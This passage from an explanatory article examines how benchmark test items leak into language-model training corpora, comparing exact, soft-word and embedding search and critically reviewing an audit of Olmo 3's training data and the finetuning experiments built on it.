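| SQuAD | Reading comprehension | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| AIME-2024 | Competition mathematics | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The figures are less precise than their decimals suggest, because the more detailed counts in the same paper differ from them by up to about two percentage points. The zeros for the 2024 competition were inevitable, since the Pile dates from 2020 and DCLM-baseline's text from 2022 or earlier. HellaSwag, a test of common sense, has no dirty items in DCLM-baseline, but 34% of its items are suspicious, so a lower threshold would have made it one of the most contaminated tests.

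MMLU's 27.7% is more worrying than SQuAD's 40%, because Xu and colleagues searched for the question itself in MMLU but for the passage in reading tests such as SQuAD. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so a large web corpus is likely to contain many of them, and the model is given the passage during the test anyway.

How much a copy could help depends on whether the answer is next to it. Xu and colleagues had a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, sort the dirty items into four types according to the surrounding text:

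| Type of match | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | Crawl 2025-05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question with the answer in the benchmark's own form | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58.0% |
| Question with the answer in other words | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Question without the answer | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| False positive | 3.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

The answer was therefore present for about 77% of dirty items in the Pile, 85% in DCLM-baseline and 64% in the 2025 crawl. These figures probably overstate the problem a little, since over a quarter of the dirty items in DCLM-baseline are reading passages, and SQuAD's answers are phrases from the passage. The false positives come from very short questions, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which turned up in unrelated dialogue.

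Most of the dirty GSM8K items in the 2025 crawl come from a dataset that tests whether models can spot mistakes. It pairs the original questions with faulty working and wrong final answers, so a model that memorised those pages would do worse on GSM8K.

These rates describe corpora, not model scores. Xu and colleagues call them a strong signal that many published results overestimate what models can do, but their study didn't test any models. The 27.7% would be the same whether a model trained on DCLM-baseline had memorised every dirty MMLU item or learned nothing from them. A developer may also have removed the copies before training, or used only part of the corpus.

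### What exact search misses

The rates also underestimate how many questions have an equivalent in the corpus, because a reworded question counts as clean. One remedy is to let individual words vary. Yoneda and colleagues give each word an embedding and search for phrases whose words are similar to the query's and in the same order, allowing some extra or missing words. The number of possible variants grows exponentially with the length of the phrase, so their program builds each variant word by word and stops if the words so far don't occur in the corpus. On 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of searches finish within 0.28 seconds.

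They report finding contaminated test items that exact search had missed. But replacing a word with a similar one can change a question's answer. "Bronze medals" and "gold medal" are fairly close by their measure, with a similarity of 0.62, but a question about who won one is not a duplicate of a question about who won the other. The method also preserves word order, so it would probably still miss a question with a completely different sentence structure, such as the one about La Gioconda.

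Computer code is harder to trace by exact search, because programmers routinely copy code and rename its variables without changing what it does. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) tested how well OLMoTrace handles this. They took fragments from a collection of 100,000 pieces of code, and 20% of the time they replaced a longer word that occurred more than twice in a fragment with a random string. They then measured how high the original ranked in the search results, using the mean reciprocal rank. Each search scores 100% if the original comes first, 50% if it comes second, 33% if it comes third, and so on, and these scores are averaged over all searches.

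| Length of fragment | OLMoTrace | Hybrid method |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1% | 10.5% |
| 15 tokens | 31.4% | 35.0% |
| 30 tokens | 39.2% | 68.9% |
| 60 tokens | 44.3% | 89.6% |
| 480 tokens | 67.3% | 99.3% |

Gurioli and colleagues' own hybrid method uses embeddings to select 100 candidates, then ranks them by how many short runs of characters they share with the fragment. Renaming a variable changes only a few of those runs, but in OLMoTrace each new name splits a matching span in two. A seven-token fragment rarely contains a renamed variable, so it usually still matches in full. A longer fragment breaks into short pieces that also occur in many other files, so the original file no longer ranks first.

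The size of the gap is uncertain. The OLMoTrace scores cover only renamed code, with no baseline to show how much the renaming lowered them, whereas only about half the fragments behind the hybrid method's scores went through the renaming procedure. This mismatch probably explains little of the gap, since the hybrid method lost only four points on average when the chance of renaming a word rose from 10% to 60%.

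## Searching a corpus by meaning

Embedding search can find the La Gioconda question, which exact search misses, because it compares texts by meaning rather than wording.

A program first cuts the corpus into chunks, since embedding models accept only a limited amount of text and a single list of numbers can't represent a whole book well. For their search of Olmo 3's training data, Spiesberger and colleagues kept chunks of 50 to 2,048 tokens. An embedding model, which is itself a neural network, turns each chunk into a list of numbers, and the program stores these lists. To trace a test question, the same model embeds the question, and the program ranks the chunks by how close their lists are to the question's list. The usual measure of closeness between two lists $u$ and $v$ is their cosine similarity:

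$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. The invented ones below have three.

| Text | Embedding | Similarity to the test question |
|---|---|---|
| Test question | (2, 1, 2) | 1 |
| Florence article | (2, 1, 1) | 0.95 |
| La Gioconda quiz | (1, 2, 2) | 0.89 |
| Chemistry worksheet | (1, 0, −1) | 0 |

For the quiz, the top of the fraction is 2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2 = 8. Both square roots are 3, so the similarity is 8/9. Only the direction of a list matters, so a text with the embedding (4, 2, 4) would score 1. Some programs use straight-line distance instead. If every list has length 1, the squared distance is $2-2\cos(u,v)$, and both measures give the same ranking.

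In this example, the article ranks above the duplicate, so the top matches have to be read. Spiesberger and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, for this. For each test item and each of five training datasets, the model judged 100 chunks from the 0.1% with the highest similarity. A stronger model then checked the pairs that the first had labelled as duplicates.

The ranking also depends on the form of the query. MBPP, a benchmark of short programming tasks, pairs each question with a Python solution. Spiesberger and colleagues searched for questions and solutions separately in the pretraining data, where code often appears without a question, and together in the post-training data, where prompts come with answers. Which texts are close to the query depends on how the embedding model was trained, and researchers have trained some embedding models to approximate influence scores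 instead of similarity in meaning.

### Finding the nearest lists

The simplest index is a flat one, which stores every embedding and compares the query with all of them. Hardt and Sun (2023) built one for the Pile in *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*. For each test text, they found similar texts in the Pile and trained the model for one step on each before it made its predictions. With 50 similar texts, the loss of a small GPT-2 model fell by about 20%.

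Hardt and Sun embedded 210 million sequences as 1,024 numbers each, which took up 810 gigabytes. One query needs about 215 billion multiplications, so they spread the index over 180 servers. Each server returned the closest texts from its own part, and another program picked the best overall. A query took 1.35 seconds on average. An attempt to repeat the work, *Reproducibility Report* (2025), describes a version with 30 servers and about 7.68 terabytes of memory as out of reach for most academic groups.

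Hardt and Sun also searched the index for 10,000 texts from the Pile's validation set, which is meant to be separate from the training data. About 4% had a nearly exact match in the training data. The nearest match became closer as they added more of the Pile to the index, so a similarity of 0.7, for example, is less remarkable in a large corpus than in a small one.

Approximate indexes save time by skipping most of the comparisons. An inverted-file index sorts the lists into groups beforehand and stores the centre of each group. Suppose 210 million lists are in 14,000 groups of 15,000. A program that compares the query with all the centres, then searches only the 20 nearest groups, makes 314,000 comparisons instead of 210 million. It will miss a close match that is just over the border in a group it didn't search. Other indexes link each list to some of its neighbours and move from link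 to link towards the query, but they can get stuck before reaching the closest list. Many indexes also round the numbers in the lists to save memory, which makes the similarities slightly wrong.

These errors do little harm in a chatbot that looks up documents, since another document will often do just as well. But in a contamination check, the missed chunk might be the only duplicate, and the test item would then wrongly count as clean.

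Contamination checks rarely need the shortcut, because comparing every test item with every chunk adds almost no computation to embedding the chunks. Spiesberger and colleagues compared each of about 2,000 test items with roughly 350 million chunks. Each chunk therefore needed 2,000 comparisons of a few thousand multiplications each, or several million multiplications in total. Embedding a 200-token chunk with an 8-billion-parameter model takes over a trillion.

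The largest open collection of this kind, MassiveDS, is also flat. In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) embedded its 1.4 trillion tokens in chunks of 256 words so that a model could look up relevant passages and read them before answering. DeepMind's RETRO had used a slightly larger collection, but it was proprietary. MassiveDS draws on RedPajama, scientific papers and other sources, and isn't the training corpus of any particular model. A match in it therefore doesn't show that a model trained on the text, but anyone can reuse the method on a model's actual training corpus, where a match would show this.

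Shao and colleagues embed and search the full collection once, retrieve many more documents than they need, and only then remove duplicates or simulate a smaller collection. An auditor could use the same method to see how a stricter filter would change the number of contaminated items, without embedding anything again.

### What it costs to embed a corpus

Spiesberger and colleagues report embedding about 260 gigabytes of text in about two days on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. Their model has 8 billion parameters and ranked second on a leading embedding benchmark. They embedded all the post-training data for Olmo 3 Instruct but only 1% of the pretraining and mid-training data, and left out the long-document stage.

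The paper's appendix lists 6.0 terabytes of pretraining data and 250 gigabytes of mid-training data. One per cent of each, plus 4.4 gigabytes of post-training data, comes to 67 gigabytes, not the reported 260. The "6.0 terabytes" may be a count of tokens or the size of compressed files. At roughly four bytes per token, Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens would take up 24 terabytes, and one per cent of that is 240 gigabytes, close to the reported total.

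The estimate for the whole corpus hardly depends on which figure is right. In either case, the 1% sample makes up over 90% of the embedded data, so embedding everything would take a little over 90 times as long, or about 190 days on eight H100s (36,000 processor-hours). Dividing 6.25 terabytes by 260 gigabytes gives only 48 days, but then the sample would have been 4% of the corpus. Ai2's cost figure for training Olmo 3 Think works out at about $2 per processor-hour. At that price, embedding the corpus would cost about $70,000, which is a lot for a university group but under 3% of what the training run cost.

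A smaller embedding model would need much less compute. Shao and colleagues used one with 177 million parameters, about 45 times fewer, which might cut the 190 days to four or five. They found that it retrieved useful passages about as well as newer and larger models. Recognising that two programming problems have the same solution is harder, so this result may not carry over to that task.

Sampling makes an audit affordable, but it makes contamination look less common than it is. If a test item has $k$ duplicates in the pretraining data, the chance that a 1% sample contains at least one is

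$$1-0.99^k.$$

A 1% sample of the corpus has a 1% chance of containing a duplicate of a test item if the corpus holds only one, about 10% if it holds ten and 63% if it holds a hundred. Multiplying the number of contaminated items found by 100 doesn't correct for this. Suppose each of 1,000 test items has ten duplicates in the corpus. The sample will contain duplicates of about 96 items. The count would be the same if 96 items had thousands of duplicates each and the other 904 had none. The true share of contaminated items is 100% in the first case and under 10% in the second. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor would have to count each item's duplicates in the sample.

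The number of duplicates per million chunks doesn't have this bias, though the estimate is noisy when duplicates are rare. Spiesberger and colleagues also kept each source's share of the corpus the same in their sample, which makes a small source less likely to drop out by chance. They found semantic duplicates for most items in two programming benchmarks, and a search of the full corpus could only have raised that share.

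### Letting individual words vary

SoftMatcha 2, a search engine by Yoneda and colleagues, is a compromise between exact search and embedding search. It uses ready-made embeddings of single words, so it doesn't need to run a neural network over the corpus. One machine without GPUs indexed 1.4 trillion tokens in 54 hours. Embedding that much text at the speed of the Olmo 3 audit would take about six weeks on eight H100s.

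For the query "olympics gold medal", the program starts with words similar to "olympics", such as "olympic" and "paralympics", and keeps those that occur in the corpus. It extends each with words similar to "gold", looks up the resulting pairs in a suffix array, and drops the pairs that never occur. It then extends the remaining pairs with words similar to "medal" in the same way. Without pruning, the number of lookups grows about 5.2 times with each word of the query. With pruning and two further shortcuts, it grows 2.3 times. Over ten words, the number grows by a factor of 4,000 instead of 14 million, which is why most searches take only a fraction of a second.

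If $c_i$ is the cosine similarity between the $i$-th word of the query and the $i$-th word of the match, the similarity of the two phrases is

$$1-\log_{\beta}\Big(1+\sum_i\big(\beta^{\,1-c_i}-1\big)\Big),\qquad \beta=10^4.$$

The result is close to the similarity of the worst-matching pair of words. For "gold medal" and "bronze medals", the word similarities are 0.63 and 0.85, so the two terms in the sum are about 29.2 and 3.0, which gives the result of 0.62. An average would be 0.74. The difference between the formula and an average grows as identical words are added to both phrases, because those words add nothing to the sum. In a ten-word phrase where only "gold" has become "bronze", the average would be 0.96, while this formula gives 0.63.

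Each extra or missing word multiplies the score by a factor below 1, and the penalty is smaller for words that carry little information. Dropping "the" from "importance of the machine learning" lowers the score only to 0.85. But the program can't match "U.S." with "United States", because it compares words one at a time.

To test it on contamination, Yoneda and colleagues took 2,564 items from seven benchmarks and searched FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. They cut each question into overlapping strings of ten tokens and flagged it if at least 80% of the strings had a match with a similarity of 0.6 or more. Exact search flagged 338 items, or 13.2%. Soft search flagged another 36, and the team checked all of them by hand:

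| Verdict | Items | Example from the benchmark | Match in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic contamination | 18 | "In order to go from national income to GDP one must" | The same words with a comma after "GDP" |
| Same template, other numbers | 11 | Two numbers have a sum of 25 and a difference of 11 | Two numbers have a sum of 139 and a difference of 19 |
| False positive | 7 | The mass of a carbon atom with 7 neutrons | A definition of the atomic mass unit |

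So 29 of the 36 (81%) survived, but the verdicts are generous. Several cases of "semantic contamination" differ from the test item only in punctuation, and an exact search that ignored commas would have found them. In another, the test question is about a law on Native American graves, while the matching passage is about a particular skeleton and only mentions the law. The template category includes "What is 123 / 8?", matched with "What is 163/4?", and by that standard any page of division practice would count as contamination. The sum-and-difference problem is much more convincing because the corpus gives the worked solution right after it.

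The team checked only the items the search flagged, so nobody knows how many reworded items it missed. The extra 1.4% therefore measures how many lightly edited copies exact search overlooks, and is little help in estimating how common semantic duplicates are.

### Why a similarity threshold isn't enough

Treating every pair above a fixed similarity score as a duplicate doesn't work, and the pairs that Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo 3's training data show why.

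Some texts are on the same topic but pose a different problem. One item from CodeForces, a benchmark of programming competition problems, gives two lowercase strings, a and b. The task is to find the length of the shortest string that contains a in one piece and the letters of b in order. A text in the post-training data also has two lowercase strings called a and b, but the task is to find how many letters one must remove from their ends to make them equal. The two problems look very alike, but the judge correctly decided that solving the second isn't enough to solve the first.

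Other texts describe a different problem that has the same solution. An MBPP task asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The matching training text asks for the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second. The string 1001 becomes −1, +1, +1, −1, and the best stretch is the middle two, with a sum of 2. The judge called this a duplicate, which is debatable, because a model that learned the second problem would still have to find the conversion to solve the first.

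A duplicate can also contain an incorrect solution. For an MBPP task about the volume of a sphere, the search found a function, apparently in C or C++, that multiplies (4/3) by π and the cube of the radius. In those languages 4/3 is rounded down to 1, so the function returns only three quarters of the volume. The same formula would be correct in Python, and a model could well learn it from this text. The judge was told to compare only the tasks, so even a completely wrong formula would not have changed its verdict.

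Length causes a different problem, because the embedding of a long chunk represents everything in it. As a rough model, suppose a chunk has $n$ equally long passages about unrelated things and its embedding is the average of theirs. If one passage is an exact copy of the test question, the chunk's similarity to the question is $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.5 for four passages and 0.25 for sixteen. Real embedding models don't simply take averages, but a long chunk that contains a short test question can easily rank below a whole page on the same topic.

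Smaller chunks help, but they require storing more lists and are more likely to separate a question from its answer. The audit also set a minimum of 50 tokens per chunk, so a page with only the Mona Lisa question and its answer would never have entered the index. Hardt and Sun embedded only the beginning of each long text, so their index can't find a question near the end of one.

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how the share of duplicates changes with similarity, using about 128,000 pairs from the two programming benchmarks. Below a similarity of 0.35, fewer than 1% of pairs were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and was 60% to 85% above 0.8. Even a very strict threshold would therefore accept many pairs that aren't duplicates.

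A high similarity threshold would also miss most of the real duplicates if pairs with lower similarity are much more common, as they usually are. Suppose 100 pairs score above 0.8, of which 70 are duplicates, and 10,000 pairs score between 0.5 and 0.6, of which 2,000 are duplicates. A threshold of 0.8 finds the 70 but misses the 2,000. Lowering it to 0.5 finds all 2,070 but adds 8,000 false matches from the lower band alone.

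A similarity threshold also doesn't carry over from one benchmark to another. For the long murder mysteries in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, the highest similarity was around 0.4, and the team found no duplicates. The logic puzzles in ZebraLogic had many high-scoring matches, but apart from exact copies, most were far easier puzzles of the same kind. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on the most similar texts that weren't duplicates, its accuracy barely changed on MuSR and MBPP and fell on ZebraLogic, so the distinction between duplicates and similar texts matters for accuracy too.

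The judge also makes mistakes, but they are easier to measure. Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand and compared their labels with the judge's. The judge accepted as duplicates at most 5.5% of the pairs labelled by hand as non-duplicates. It was weaker on training texts that pose a more general problem than the test item, where it missed 30% of the duplicates for CodeForces and 17% for MBPP.

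## Semantic duplicates of test questions

Researchers have defined semantic duplicates in several ways, and whether a more general problem counts as a duplicate of a test item depends on the definition. Spiesberger and colleagues use a functional definition, under which learning to solve the training text must be enough to solve the test item. They call the presence of such duplicates in the training data "soft contamination".

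Earlier definitions were narrower. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues studied rephrased samples, which they made by paraphrasing test items or translating them into another language. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on these samples matched GPT-4's scores on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. The result shows how much rephrased test items can raise a score, but not how common they are in a normal corpus, because the researchers made the samples themselves.

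Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) compared programs instead of questions. In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, they searched training data for code that resembles a benchmark's reference solutions and scored the closest match from 0 to 100. StarCoderBase, trained on a large code collection called the Stack, solved 41.6% of MBPP's 500 test problems. It solved 33.8% of the problems without a perfect match in the training data, which implies that at least 12% of the 500 had one. It solved 29.7% of the problems without a match above 80. These drops don't measure the effect of contamination, because a task that many programmers have written code for is probably easy, and the model might have solved it anyway.

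### The definitions on two examples

Item 297 of MBPP reads "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure." The function should turn [1, [2, 3], [[4], 5]] into [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. The benchmark's solution keeps a stack of lists still to unpack, takes elements off the end, and reverses the result. In Olmo 3's mid-training data, Spiesberger and colleagues found a fragment of a program that does the same job with a function that calls itself on each inner list. The fragment starts in the middle of the program's documentation and doesn't include a question.

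The task in item 431 is to report whether two lists have at least one element in common. In a matching text from the post-training data, the task is to list all the elements that two lists share. The second task is more general, since checking whether its result is empty solves the first.

Both training texts are duplicates under the functional definition. The other verdicts in the table are only interpretations of the narrower definitions, because neither earlier team judged these pairs.

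| Training text | Functional definition | Rephrased sample | Similar code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattening a list by recursion (item 297) | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
| Listing all shared elements (item 431) | Yes | No | Probably not |

The fragment for item 297 describes the same task in other words, so someone looking for rephrased samples would probably count it as one. But it would probably score low in a comparison of the code, because the two programs work differently. For item 431, the benchmark's solution uses two nested loops, while the training text solves the task in one line.

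The choice of definition makes a large difference to the results. Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model sort 1,150 pairs from CodeForces and 1,200 from MBPP by the form of duplication:

| Form of duplication | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| In another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| In another human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
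| Opposite problem, same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

The first four rows, which cover copying, rewording and translation, add up to 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs. A definition limited to these forms would exclude about 70% of the pairs the team found.

The largest category is also the most doubtful, because recognising which algorithm fits a problem is often the hard part of a programming competition. The judge's instructions for CodeForces were also looser than the functional definition. The judge had to count problems that share a key insight with the test item, and a second model then checked whether the training problem offers "significant algorithmic insight" for a major part of the test problem, which isn't always enough to solve it.

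### What was in Olmo 3's training data

The search covered all the post-training data for Olmo 3 Instruct and a 1% sample of the pretraining and mid-training data.

| Benchmark | Test items | Found in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 257 | Semantic duplicates of 100% |
| CodeForces | 468 | Semantic duplicates of 75.9% |
| ZebraLogic | 1,000 | Exact copies of at least 49.5%, few semantic duplicates |
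| MuSR | 250 | None |

Earlier versions of the paper gave other figures, such as 77.5% for CodeForces and 70% for ZebraLogic.

MBPP tasks, such as picking the even numbers out of a list, are simple enough for a beginner, and unsurprisingly the corpus has equivalents of all of them. CodeForces problems are harder and more varied, and the easier ones were more likely to have a duplicate.

Spiesberger and colleagues call their percentages lower bounds, because they read only the closest matches and the judge missed some duplicates, mainly those that pose a more general problem. The judge accepted at least 96% of the hand-labelled pairs in which both items state the same task, but it also accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates.

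That last figure matters because the judge read up to 500 pairs for each test item. If it wrongly accepted 5% of them, an item with no duplicates could still get 25 false ones. The second model rechecked the accepted pairs, which should have removed many of these errors, though it's unclear how many. The MBPP result depends little on these errors, since about 90% of the items have a duplicate as their single closest match.

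The CodeForces result is less secure. Only 28.4% of the problems have a duplicate as their closest match, and the share with any duplicate rises to 75.9% as the judge checks more matches. Checking more pairs finds more real duplicates but also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. The team confirmed 1,150 pairs out of up to 234,000, or about one in 200. Even an error rate of a fraction of a percent could have produced many of these, and a check on 190 pairs can't rule that out. Calling 75.9% a lower bound therefore seems too strong.

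Some CodeForces duplicates also have wrong solutions, as the MBPP duplicate with the sphere formula does. One problem asks how many triangular pieces someone can cut from a cake shaped like a regular polygon, using only cuts between corners that are already marked. A post-training example poses a harder version that allows a number of extra marked corners, and is the same as the test problem when that number is zero. For an eight-sided cake with corners 1, 2, 5 and 6 marked, the program in that example returns 4, but the correct answer is 2, so a model that learned this program would fail the test problem.

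The reinforcement learning data contained copies of actual ZebraLogic test puzzles until the Olmo team fixed the error. At least 70% of the test puzzles with a grid of four by four or larger had a copy.

Olmo 3 Instruct scored 18% on ZebraLogic after training on supervised examples, 28.4% after training on preference pairs and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues think the last increase is probably due to the leak. It may be, but the score had already risen by 10.4 points during training on preference pairs, where they found no copies, so the leak isn't needed to explain a further 4.5 points. Comparing progress on the leaked puzzles with progress on other puzzles of the same size would be more informative.

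### Why filters miss them

Developers mostly decontaminate by matching text. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed what nine model releases, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5, disclose about decontamination. Every method the developers named compares strings, usually runs of 10 to 20 words or tokens, though the Gemini 2.5 report also mentions a semantic method without explaining it.

Item 297 shows why this doesn't work well. Its question is ten words long, so a filter that looks for runs of 13 words can't find a match in the question alone. It could match the benchmark's solution, but a program that flattens lists by recursion shares hardly any code with that solution.

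Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced several published filters and applied them to the duplicate pairs they had found. The table lists the share of pairs each filter would remove.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (matching strings of 50 characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3 (matching runs of 13 words) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3 | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
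| All tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These percentages probably make the filters look worse than they are, because the Olmo team had already filtered the corpus and any duplicates they removed could not be counted among those the filters catch. But the test does show that a second round of text matching would miss most of the duplicates left by the first. Riddell and colleagues found something similar in the Stack, which still contained traces of MBPP and HumanEval problems after its creators had used string matching to remove them.

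Text matching can also remove text that isn't a duplicate. Yang and colleagues give an example from MMLU in which two different questions have the same answer options, so a filter that looks for shared runs of words treats them as copies. They propose having a language model compare each test item with the most similar training texts, and they used this method to find rephrased test items in the Stack and RedPajama. Spiesberger and colleagues use much the same method on a larger scale.

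### Training on duplicates of half a benchmark

To find out how duplicates affect a score, Spiesberger and colleagues finetuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct, giving the finished model a short extra round of training. They split each benchmark in half, trained the model on duplicates of one half only, and tested it on the original questions from both halves, with eight attempts per question. If only the duplicated half improves, the model has probably memorised something about those items, but if the other half improves too, it has learned something that applies to the whole benchmark.

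They also tested each model on a control benchmark from a similar field. They call an improvement shallow generalization if it extends to the held-out half but not to the control.

The team made most of the duplicates itself. Each MuSR murder mystery is based on a logic tree, a diagram of the facts that lead to the murderer. A program could therefore write a new story from the same tree or from one with irrelevant branches changed. For ZebraLogic, the team reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues, or replaced categories, such as colours with shapes. For MBPP, Claude Opus 4.5 reworded the tasks and wrote new Python solutions. Opus also wrote the step-by-step answers that the model trained on.

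The table lists the percentage of correct answers. Ranges cover several kinds of duplicates or several sources of similar texts. A single figure for both halves is the score on the whole benchmark.

| Benchmark and training texts | Duplicated half | Held-out half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR** (control: TrueDetective) | | | |
| No finetuning | 66.0 | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
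| Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| Similar texts, no duplicates | 65.3–68.6 | 65.3–68.6 | 25.1–26.7 |
| **ZebraLogic** (control: ARC-Challenge) | | | |
| No finetuning | 36.9 | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| Semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 49.3–50.7 |
| Similar texts, no duplicates | 22.9 | 22.9 | – |
| **MBPP** (control: HumanEval) | | | |
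| No finetuning | 46.4 | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar texts, no duplicates | 48.8 | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, the model gained about 20 points on both halves, with almost no difference between exact and semantic duplicates. This large gain is hard to attribute to duplication. Duplicates of some mysteries helped about as much with the others, so new mysteries from the same generator would probably have worked as well. The model seems to have learned how to solve this type of puzzle, which is closer to what researchers call training on the test task.

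The finetuned model also seems to have learned a good deal from Opus, which scores 91.6% on MuSR. The finetuned model reached only 81% to 83% when the worked answers came from GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84%.

Semantic duplicates barely helped on ZebraLogic. The largest gain was 2.3 points, on the duplicated half. Combining all three kinds of changes lowered accuracy by about nine points on both halves, perhaps because those puzzles and their worked answers had become too different from the originals. Exact copies did help, including on the held-out half.

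On MBPP, exact copies mainly helped with the copied items, while semantic duplicates raised the score on the held-out half by 7 points. That gain is uncertain because each half has only about 210 tasks, which gives each score a standard error of about 3.4 points. The team also noticed that the original model scored about six points higher on the held-out half than on the other. Its starting score on the held-out half was therefore nearer 49% than 46%, which reduces the gain to about four points.

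Spiesberger and colleagues conclude from the rows for similar texts that duplication, rather than a shared topic, causes the gains. The MBPP results fit this, although the differences are small. The MuSR comparison provides little evidence because the corpus contains nothing like a MuSR mystery, so the "similar" texts were only the closest available. On ZebraLogic, the similar texts lowered the score by 14 points, so they must have differed from the duplicates in some other harmful way, possibly in how their answers were written.

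### A more realistic dose

A model that trains on little except duplicates is not a realistic case, so the team estimated how common duplicates are in practice. For each MBPP item, they took random samples from the 0.1% of training texts with the highest similarity. About 40% of the sampled texts were duplicates, which gives a rate of

$$0.001 \times 0.40 = 0.0004,$$

or 4 in 10,000 training texts for each test item.

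This rate is hard to reconcile with other figures in the paper. The search compared each test item with about 350 million texts, so an average MBPP item should have 140,000 duplicates. The appendix instead mentions "tens to one hundred" per item in the entire dataset. That figure may include only the pairs that the judge read, but 140,000 texts on a problem such as finding the volume of a sphere seems like a lot for a sample that is mostly web pages. The rate is more believable for post-training data, which is full of short Python exercises.

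The team then added duplicates at this rate to a set of 10,000 ordinary post-training examples, replacing 500 of them with four semantic duplicates for each of 125 MuSR items. Each item had 4 duplicates in 10,000 texts, but together the duplicates made up 5% of the data. For Olmo 3 and two open-weight models, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, the team trained one copy of the base model on this contaminated set and another on the clean set, for ten passes each. The table lists the accuracy on the 125 held-out items.

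| Model | Before | Clean, 5 passes | Contaminated, 5 passes | Clean, 10 passes | Contaminated, 10 passes | Gap after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 49.8 | 57.4 | 56.5 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2 | 53.8 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 56.4 | 69.0 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 11.4 |

After ten passes, the contaminated models were 13 to 17 points ahead on items with duplicates in the training data and 10 to 11 points ahead on the held-out items, which had none. A third copy of each model, trained on exact duplicates, did no better on the held-out items than the copy trained on semantic duplicates, apart from a negligible 0.3 points for Qwen3.5. For Olmo 3, exact duplicates gave no gain on these items. That makes sense, since four different versions of a mystery offer more to learn from than four identical ones.

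The Olmo 3 result is the weakest of the three. The clean model was slightly ahead after five passes, but by the tenth it had lost 6.4 points while the contaminated model had gained 5.9. More than half of the final gap therefore comes from the clean model getting worse. The contaminated model's final score is only 5 points above the clean model's score after five passes. The two Qwen results don't have this problem, because their clean models kept improving.

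The reported significance tests compare scores across test items. They don't account for how much the result would vary if the team repeated the training, and the clean Olmo 3 model's drop suggests this variation could be considerable.

### Are benchmark scores confounded?

Spiesberger and colleagues argue that corpora contain duplicates of many test items and that filters miss them. Training on these duplicates at the rate they naturally occur raises scores across the benchmark but not on related tests. They conclude that higher benchmark scores reflect some mixture of better general ability and more duplicates in the training data.

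The claims about presence and filtering hold up well for simple programming tasks but don't hold for benchmarks in general, since the search found no duplicates for MuSR and very few apart from exact copies for ZebraLogic. Olmo 3 Instruct also scored 66% on MuSR before finetuning, which shows that a model can do better than chance on a reasoning benchmark without any known duplicates of it in the training data.

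The weakest step is the choice of natural rate. The team took it from MBPP, whose tasks are so simple that programmers often reinvent them, and applied it to MuSR, where they observed a natural rate of zero. CodeForces would have been a more cautious source. The team confirmed about 2.5 duplicates per CodeForces problem among 350 million texts. The true number is probably higher, because the judge read only the closest matches, but it would have to be tens of thousands of times higher to reach 4 in 10,000. The team had a good reason to use MuSR, since a benchmark without existing duplicates let them control what the model saw. Their experiment shows what would happen if a benchmark like MuSR were as contaminated as MBPP, but it gives no evidence that any such benchmark is that contaminated.

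The held-out gain also depends on the number of passes over the duplicates. The models were trained on each duplicate ten times, whereas a model is usually trained on a web page once or a few times in pretraining. After five passes, the gain was 12.6 points for Qwen3.5, 5.2 for Qwen3 and zero for Olmo 3.

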